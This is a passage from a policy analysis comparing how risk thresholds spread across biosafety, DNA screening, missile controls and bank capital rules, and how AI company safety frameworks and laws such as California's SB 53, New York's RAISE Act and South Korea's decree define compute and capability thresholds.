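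WHO's new approach has not fully replaced the old one, at least in the United States, where the levels began. In August 2026, more than five years after WHO's change, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that still defined laboratory research by levels 1 to 4. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) suggests that the policy could serve as a global model. The draft also requires risk assessments and asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, so NIH has not rejected WHO's reasoning. But institutions have built laboratories, committees and funding rules around the levels, and these are harder to replace than a manual.

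Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction to WHO's, from fixed standards at each level towards arguing that the remaining risk is low. But WHO could draw on decades of infection records, so it had a better basis than AI developers for deciding which fixed safeguards to give up.

### DNA synthesis screening

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening an order means comparing it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. The threshold is the DNA length at which screening begins. A lower threshold is stricter because it makes it harder to split a dangerous gene into pieces too short to screen.

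Researchers drew attention to the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus through chemical synthesis, and a *Guardian* reporter did so again in 2006 by having a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Companies acted before governments. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that five providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and wrote a common screening protocol. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported at the time that the five made 80% of all synthesised genes. The shared protocol made it harder for a buyer to try one company after another until one sold without screening, a practice that Hopkins (2026) calls venue shopping in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

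The US health department followed in 2010 with voluntary guidance, the first from any national government according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Government and industry then influenced each other. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how industry turned the government's guidance into standards, which industry updated in 2017. So a company executive today can correctly describe the industry protocol as based on government guidance, although the protocol's first version is older than that guidance.

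The consortium's founders promised to screen the complete sequence of every gene order. The accepted minimum became 200 base pairs, the paired "letters" of double-stranded DNA. Battelle's *Why Screen Sequences 200 bp at a Time?* gives two reasons: genes are typically at least that long, and checking shorter stretches produces more false alarms, which take time and money to investigate. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) noted that members were still using the 200-base-pair minimum.

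In 2023, the health department cut the recommended screening length to 50 nucleotides, the single letters of a genetic sequence. It also extended its guidance to single-stranded DNA and to RNA, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. The White House then made screening a condition of federal research funding. Its 2024 framework set the length at 200 nucleotides, which was due to drop to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In May 2025, before the lower number took effect, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

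The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that researchers with federal life-sciences funding may now buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. That minimum length is a quarter of the previous one, but the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, about a year later than the 2024 framework had planned for the stricter number.

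The international spread is less complete. In March 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for making synthetic genes that includes provisions on screening, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins thinks access to the American market may do more to spread screening than diplomacy, much as the Brussels effect would spread a European rule. But a supplier can avoid the American rule by selling only to private customers, or only in its own country. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's providers at about 34%.

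Checks on compliance have been weak for most of this history. Writing as a provider of synthetic DNA in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the consortium's protocol "largely an honor system". Companies ask one another to comply, Gammack writes, and one that skips screening may win the order. Under the new American policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

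Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market. This is good evidence for the California effect, since these companies already pay for screening. It also shows that the largest companies could not make the remaining suppliers follow the protocol, even with most of the market behind it.

### The missile regime's 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among governments to limit exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its best-known threshold is the ability to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States introduced its own export controls in 1982 and then led the effort to create the regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

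The founders took the range from the Soviet-designed Scud. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* explains that experts at the time thought the Scud's performance was about the minimum for delivering a nuclear warhead. The numbers have stayed the same since, but members have made the regime stricter on paper by widening what it covers. In the early 1990s they added systems for delivering chemical and biological weapons, as well as cruise missiles and drones.

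Membership grew from seven states to 35, but SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that growth had largely stopped in the early 2000s because members could not agree on whom to admit. Other states came to apply the threshold for different reasons:

- Israel gave the United States a pledge to follow the guidelines, which exempts it from possible sanctions under American export law.
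- China agreed to apply the guidelines, although sources date its commitment to either 1992 or 2004. Its membership application is still under review because of concerns about how well it implements them.
- Cyprus and Iraq adopted the guidelines and control list to meet obligations from the UN Security Council.

These examples, except the dates for China, come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. In 2014 the regime's members created a formal procedure for outside states to adopt the rules and be recognized for doing so. Only Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had completed it by the time of SIPRI's report. This suggests that recognition alone attracts few states.

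American pressure probably explains part of the regime's reach. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the regime has no penalties of its own, but a US law allows sanctions over exports of restricted items, and the United States has used it against China. Otherwise, each member decides on its own export licences, so enforcement depends heavily on the United States, which can choose which violations to punish. States may also have wanted the status that comes with joining. The Center suggests that India joined in 2016 partly to make its long-range missiles look more legitimate to other members.

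The regime's consensus rule makes its control lists hard to update. According to the Arms Control Association, a single state can block changes for political reasons.

### The Basel capital ratio

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, which central bank governors from the Group of Ten (G10) countries had set up in 1974, released an agreement that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

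Only the Basel Committee's members negotiated the framework that set the 8% minimum, but BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* records that virtually all countries with active international banks eventually introduced it. Other countries probably had a commercial reason to follow, because a bank below a well-known international minimum could look risky to foreign lenders and regulators. Adoption alone does not show that banks in every country held equally safe amounts of capital.

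The agreement left room for differences in the calculation. Banks first multiply each asset by a risk weight, then hold 8% of the result:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

Corporate bonds had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of them. Central banks could choose a weight of 0, 10, 20 or 50% for loans to domestic public bodies, according to Finance Train's training guide *Introduction to Basel Capital Accord*. Two countries could therefore both enforce the 8% ratio faithfully while one required no capital for a $100 million loan of this kind and the other required $4 million.

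The committee later tightened the rules. In 1991 it defined more precisely which reserves against loan losses could count as capital. After the 2008 financial crisis it raised requirements for particularly risky products and introduced the first global minimum for liquidity, meaning cash and assets a bank can sell quickly. It also proposed a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposure without using risk weights. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, notes that G20 leaders endorsed this third version of the framework in 2010 and pledged to implement it consistently.

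National regulators supervise the banks, and the committee monitors whether its members have adopted the rules. In September 1993 it confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business met the 1988 minimum. It now publishes regular progress reports under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, according to WallStreetMojo, a finance education site. Of the four thresholds, this one has the most developed system for checking whether countries follow a shared rule.

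### Lessons from the comparison

| | Who set it | Main route | Change in stringency | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | US agencies and WHO | Manuals and training | Costlier buildings, then WHO replaced fixed levels with local assessment | Mostly the laboratory itself |
| DNA screening length | Industry and the US government | Industry protocol, guidance, then funding conditions | From 200 to 50 | Largely the companies themselves; NIST under the 2026 policy |
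| Missile range and payload | The G7, led by the US | Membership, pledges and sanctions | Same numbers, wider scope | Each government, with US sanctions |
| Bank capital ratio | G10 central banks | Negotiation, then adoption by others | Higher requirements after 2008 | National regulators and the Basel Committee |

A number or label seems to spread more easily than the judgement needed to apply it. Countries adopted the 8% ratio but could choose some of the weights, and laboratories adopted the four levels but often skipped the assessment. Companies or states that copy a capability trigger without its test would have the same problem. The Basel Committee's experience suggests that a shared threshold also needs shared rules for calculating it and someone to compare how countries apply those rules.

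Outside pressure mattered more where the harm would fall on other people. Laboratory workers were the main victims of poor biosafety. According to the National Research Council, CDC recorded 109 laboratory infections among staff at its facilities between 1947 and 1973, and none spread to family or community contacts. Laboratories therefore had a reason to protect themselves even under a voluntary code. A DNA supplier that sells to an attacker may never suffer the consequences, and the same is true of an AI developer whose model helps one. In this respect AI is closer to DNA synthesis, where many companies that screen voluntarily have concluded that voluntary rules are not enough.

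The comparison probably makes international thresholds look easier than they would be for AI capability. Anyone can count the nucleotides in a DNA order, and engineers can estimate how far a missile will fly with a given payload. A capital ratio takes more judgement, but banks start from accounts that others can audit. The central difficulty of a capability test is that a model may be able to do something its testers failed to elicit, and none of these quantities has that problem. Compute thresholds are therefore closer to the missile and DNA cases than capability thresholds are.

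Of the four, biosafety levels are the best match for capability thresholds, because both depend on a judgement about danger. They were also the standard that users most clearly misunderstood as it spread, confusing risk groups with biosafety levels. WHO's early investment in training may have mattered as much as its text, but it did not prevent this confusion.

AI developers would also have much less time to correct such mistakes. Banks had more than four years to reach the 8% ratio. WHO took 37 years to abandon fixed levels, and the missile regime has kept its original figures for almost four decades. The missile figures remain usable because the distance a missile must travel to reach a target does not change much. AI capabilities can change substantially between two meetings of an international committee, so a threshold could be out of date before most countries have adopted it.

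## How far company frameworks use the same thresholds

AI companies largely agree on which dangers call for a threshold. They agree less on how capable a model has to be to reach one, and least on how to test whether it has. Their published frameworks are better evidence of what they have promised than of what they would decide about a real model.

### What the frameworks have in common

In December 2025, METR recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

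| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

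These totals make the frameworks look more alike than they are, because each total counts a different set of companies. Magic, which develops coding models, has capability thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, while Naver has the conditions but not the thresholds. Amazon and xAI describe when they would hold back a release but not when they would stop developing a model. Only six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

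METR's count of eight used the version of Anthropic's policy in force at the time. Anthropic has since made its commitments to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing, so the eight now include a weaker commitment.

Eleven of the twelve companies name chemical or biological weapons as a risk. The exception, Cohere, concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Ten name cyber attacks, but only six name automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies agree little on other risks. For example, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include large-scale manipulation, but most others do not. The risk has spread further than the other three parts of a threshold, probably because naming a risk commits a company to very little.

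### How firm the commitments are

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how much it required of the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to measure how much frameworks require. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

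Each company received a percentage score for each criterion, supported by quotations and reasons, for a total of 780 scores. Stelling and colleagues then weighted these and combined them into an overall score for each company. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This figure can be much higher than any company's own score. For example, if one company scored 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 60%, each would average 30%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each criterion would score 60%. The gap between the combined score and the companies' own scores shows how scattered good practices are, and it would be zero if all twelve companies had made identical commitments.

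The gap is widest for governance, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median score is 20%. METR found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but these evidently differ greatly between companies. Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies 0% for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic received 75%.

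For risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, the gap is only 22 percentage points, mainly because even the best practices score 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Some of the same researchers developed them in earlier work, drawing on older industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Scoring also involves judgement, and companies get credit for what they have written whether or not they follow it. The choice of criteria probably affects the differences between companies less than it affects their absolute scores.

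### Current wording at three leading companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind side by side. The table below uses the paper's quotations for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but uses Anthropic's newer July 2026 policy. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has essentially the same biological threshold as the 2025 version quoted here.

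| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower biological | Helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Helps "novice" actors create known threats | Helps "low to medium resourced actors", adding expected harm at severe scale |
| Upper biological | Replaces the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon | Helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the work without people | None |
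| Cyber | None | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with "high impact cyber attacks", adding expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

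### Biological weapons in the hands of non-experts

The companies' thresholds are most alike for models that could help people without specialist training. At least eight of the nine companies with capability thresholds have one for a model that helps such people, or people with modest resources, work towards a biological weapon. According to METR, G42's covers a person with "only introductory biology experience", and Meta's covers "low and moderate skill actors". In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found similar wording at Amazon and in draft guidance from NIST. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Frontier Model Forum has claimed that a consensus on biosafety is emerging, and these texts support that claim for thresholds about non-experts.

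The frameworks agree less on how much damage the weapon must be able to do. Suppose a model helps a student make a known toxin that could kill ten people. On its wording alone, OpenAI's threshold would cover this, although OpenAI says its thresholds are meant for severe harm. Anthropic's would not, because it requires the potential for catastrophic damage, and neither would Magic's, which requires a "viable pandemic agent".

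Companies also disagree about who counts as a non-expert. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. When Amazon tested a model, it required participants in the biology group to have passed at least one relevant college course but not to have finished a biology degree. A biology graduate would be within Anthropic's threshold but too expert for Amazon's test. Google DeepMind refers to resources rather than skill. Anterola and colleagues think this implies a similar level of expertise, but a skilled biologist with no money would need different help from a wealthy amateur.

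Microsoft splits the same group in two. Its "High" level covers a model that gives meaningful help to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, in making and delivering a known weapon. Its "Critical" level covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that helps science graduates but not complete beginners would reach "High", the second-highest of Microsoft's four levels.

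Readers cannot tell from the texts whether the companies copied one another or drew on the same advice. Matching arbitrary details would be better evidence of copying, but at the lower biological threshold such details differ. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have used different baseline years.

The closest match is between the upper levels of OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks. Both have a "Critical" level that covers helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. One probably borrowed it from the other, although both could have taken it from a third text.

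### Novel weapons and cyber attacks

The companies do not share a threshold for novel biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold is a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, after acknowledging that many models already met a literal reading of the previous version.

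A model can cross OpenAI's upper threshold by helping a single expert. It can also cross it if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without people, even if governments already regulate the agent. Such a model would not necessarily cross Anthropic's upper threshold, which covers only novel weapons. Google DeepMind had no upper biological threshold in September 2025.

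The companies differ more on cyber attacks. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic has none in its July 2026 policy. Anthropic listed the risk in its 2025 policy but wrote that the exact threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the category in February 2026.

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's lower cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the expected harm. A model that could break into well-defended networks on its own would cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Google DeepMind's if, for example, defenders used the same ability to fix weaknesses first. OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at either of the other companies.

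### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and two of them give numbers. OpenAI's trigger is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling, which it defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Anterola and colleagues calculate that these amount to the same extra progress if "several months" means three:

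extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

In both cases the company ends up a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The calculation assumes both companies start from the same normal rate. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's figure rises to 24 months.

The two triggers differ even when the amount of extra progress is the same. Steady progress at three times the normal rate would meet Anthropic's numerical condition but would never reach the pace OpenAI specifies. A company relying on OpenAI's figure could therefore allow much more acceleration before it had to act.

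Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 it explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The threshold can also be met without any measured acceleration, if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

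Google DeepMind gives no number, so its wording is compatible with the other two frameworks. This makes agreement easier, but it leaves Google DeepMind free to decide what "substantially" means when it applies the threshold.

### Tests and pass marks

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. According to Anterola and colleagues, the leading models score about 52% on it, and human experts about 22%. But Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which results would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold, so another company could reach a different conclusion from the same score.

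The companies also compare their models against different baselines. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its upper biological threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta compares its models with textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

Meta's baseline could weaken its threshold over time. If a rival has already released a model that gives dangerous help, a Meta model with the same ability adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do, so Meta could conclude that its model is below the threshold, however dangerous both models are. In the version METR examined, Meta also based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which raises the same problem. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors,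 standards could weaken across the industry.

xAI differs from most companies by relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR notes. A benchmark with a pass mark should be easier to copy than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", and outsiders can check the result if the questions are available. The disadvantage is that a score may say little about how much a model would help a real attacker. xAI also describes its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize", so publishing them does not oblige it to use them.

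A study that Gupta and colleagues ran on an Amazon model before its release shows how much depends on the choice of criterion. Most of the researchers work or used to work at Amazon. They asked 527 people with limited training to plan attacks in simulated scenarios. One group planned without the model and then revised its plans with the model's help. Another had only ordinary internet access, and a third used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

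The researchers would find "material uplift" only if the model improved at least one measure of quality, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The researchers also checked whether the model gave expert-level instruction and how likely the plans were to succeed. The table shows whether the model met three of the criteria.

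| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level instruction at least 10% of the time | Yes (69%) | Yes (19%) | Yes (68%) | Yes (26%) |
| Material uplift compared with internet access | No | No | Yes | No |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or nuclear material reaches the pass mark | No (11%; pass mark 55%) | No (7%; pass mark 26%) | Yes (23%; pass mark 7%) | No (8%; pass mark 17%) |

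The model would have crossed a company's threshold in all four fields if the trigger were expert-level instruction, but in only one if it were material uplift. Amazon's researchers would conclude that a model provided uplift only if it met all their criteria.

The pass marks for delivery also affect the result. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they come from the share of known past plots in which attackers used the agent. This was 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%) and 3 of 42 radiological ones (7%). The radiological plans, with an estimated 23% chance of delivery, would have failed under the chemical pass mark, and the chemical plans, with an estimated 11% chance, would have passed under the radiological one. But the pass marks do not explain the finding of material uplift, which was based on the same rule in every field.

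Radiological weapons are also outside the current weapons thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's researchers found material uplift only in the radiological field, so their finding would not have counted under either company's threshold. The finding is somewhat uncertain because nobody carried out the plans and the scores are experts' estimates. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

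Gupta and colleagues argue that their criteria cover what most safety frameworks have in common, but their own mapping only partly supports this. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NIST all refer to non-experts in some form and to both making and using a weapon. But only Amazon requires that the model help people to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Several of the criteria closely follow Amazon's wording, so another company that adopted them would partly be adopting Amazon's threshold.

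### Similar thresholds, different decisions

The general idea that a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards has spread across company frameworks, but they differ on what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at its "High" level, and during development at its "Critical" level. Meta's policy, according to METR, was to stop development at its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment and safeguards are.

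Companies with similarly worded thresholds have not always made the same decision either. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards for the lower biological threshold as a precaution, and OpenAI did so for GPT-5 without evidence it considered definitive. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its own threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google DeepMind may have required stronger evidence before acting. Comparing the wording of the thresholds cannot show which explanation is right. Someone would have to run the same tests on all three companies' models and see how each company judged the results.

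Cyber attacks allow a closer comparison between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both had results from the same 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and started a programme to give trusted users access. Anthropic, whose model did better on the test, had no cyber threshold, so its policy did not require it to add safeguards, although it remained free to take precautions.

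## How thresholds move from one law to another

Legislators copy each other more openly than companies do. New York's law on frontier models repeats whole paragraphs of California's, and South Korea's government said it was following the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations. None of these laws sets the level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards, so other governments have no such level to copy.

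### 10^26 operations, from a revoked order to three jurisdictions

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report to the federal government on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This was an interim figure until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already put 10^26 into a bill.

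| Text | Date | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | More than 10^25 | None for the presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Passed June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million |
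| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| South Korea's enforcement decree | In force January 2026 | At least 10^26 | Several, including state-of-the-art technology |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Signed March 2026 | More than 10^26 | As in California, plus a link to New York |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the order's phrase word for word, including "integer or floating-point", a detail arbitrary enough to suggest copying. The phrase probably came through SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), acknowledges that SB 53 draws on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by experts whom Newsom convened after the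 veto. The analysis misstates SB 1047's threshold as operations per second, a measure of speed, when the threshold counts all the operations used in training.

New York legislators seem to have taken the compute threshold from California twice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed in June 2025, combined 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also included SB 1047's term "critical harm" and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed that version and adopted SB 53's definition, including the executive order's original phrase. Like California's, it counts the computation used for later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. Neither state included the order's lower threshold for biological models.

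South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and left the training-compute threshold to a government decree. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials said they chose 10^26 floating-point operations in view of foreign rules such as the American standard. A footnote compares California's 10^26 with the EU's 10^25. The explanation and footnote are much better evidence of copying than a matching number alone.

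It is less clear which American text the officials used. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* suggests that the number was already in the ministry's draft of 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Officials may have taken it from the revoked federal order or from California's unfinished bill, and later cited the finished law as support.

South Korea copied the threshold of 10^26 operations but added other criteria. A system must meet all of them at once, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The government believes that no current model qualifies, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the developer of a qualifying model might have to set up a risk management plan and measures to protect users. The maximum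 fine under the Act is 30 million won (about €21,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

### Who copied the EU's 10^25

None of these laws uses the EU's threshold, although their drafters knew about it. The experts advising California pointed legislators to it, and the Korean ministry compared it with South Korea's threshold in its announcement. Both governments chose a threshold ten times higher. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is below the threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

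Min writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that many observers had expected South Korea to follow the EU's model. The Korean ministry, however, described its approach as promoting the industry rather than regulating it, with only the minimum necessary requirements.

CEPA found that few countries had copied the EU Act as a whole. Peru has passed two laws that resemble it, while only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The Canadian bill had in fact lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk and transparency but left out its heavy pre-launch inspections. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, which would include the 10^25 compute threshold, but it belongs to the EU's single market and routinely adopts such rules.

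CEPA's finding is good evidence against a strong de jure Brussels effect so far. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because CEPA did not examine them separately and a country could copy one number without the rest of the Act. The Korean and Californian documents provide some of the missing evidence, since they show that drafters considered the EU's number and chose another.

California may also have borrowed some flexibility from the EU's AI Act. The experts' report praised the Act for letting regulators consider factors other than computation, such as a model's test results, its energy consumption or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. SB 53 allows much less flexibility. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definition of a frontier model every year,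 but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

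- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The casualty figure changed late in California, where the draft described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 still required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York's June version required 100 or more, and both texts referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The two states were therefore using related language before either had a law, but the dates do not show which state borrowed from the other or whether both drew on SB 1047.

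New York's final definition has California's new figure of 50, its new wording on property and the same list of crimes in the same order. New York's earlier version covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Replacing this with California's four crimes narrowed the definition and is hard to explain except as copying.

The definition settles what a model should be compared with, a question companies answer differently in their own frameworks. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous information from its model by showing that a rival's model already provides it. Meta's approach of comparing its models with existing AI could allow that excuse. California and New York have written this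 part of a test into law, but the exception covers only information, not practical help such as troubleshooting an experiment.

"Expert-level assistance" looks more like a capability threshold. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the policy analyst Gluck (2026) calls it a relatively high standard. But in the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four weapons fields, and the researchers found material uplift in only one. Neither law specifies a test for expert-level assistance, so how high the standard is depends on how a court or regulator would test for it.

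### Whether New York weakened its law to match California's

Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the June version of New York's AI bill and proposed replacement text nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that her office insisted on California's approach. The Public Press estimated that the industry-friendly provisions New York adopted match California's text by about 95%.

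| | New York, June 2025 | California, September 2025 | New York, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it is evidence of increased risk | Report if it causes death or injury | Report if it causes death or injury |
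| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York weakened its law, and the largest loss was the ban on release, the only provision that could have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold also matters. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI developers raise very large sums from investors while earning little.

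The sponsors won back some requirements. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They must also register with a new state office, which can make rules. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California asks how they "approach" them, though Gluck doubts that the different verb matters much. The shorter deadline does less than it seems to, because the new definition of an incident excludes most thefts of model weights until someone has been hurt.

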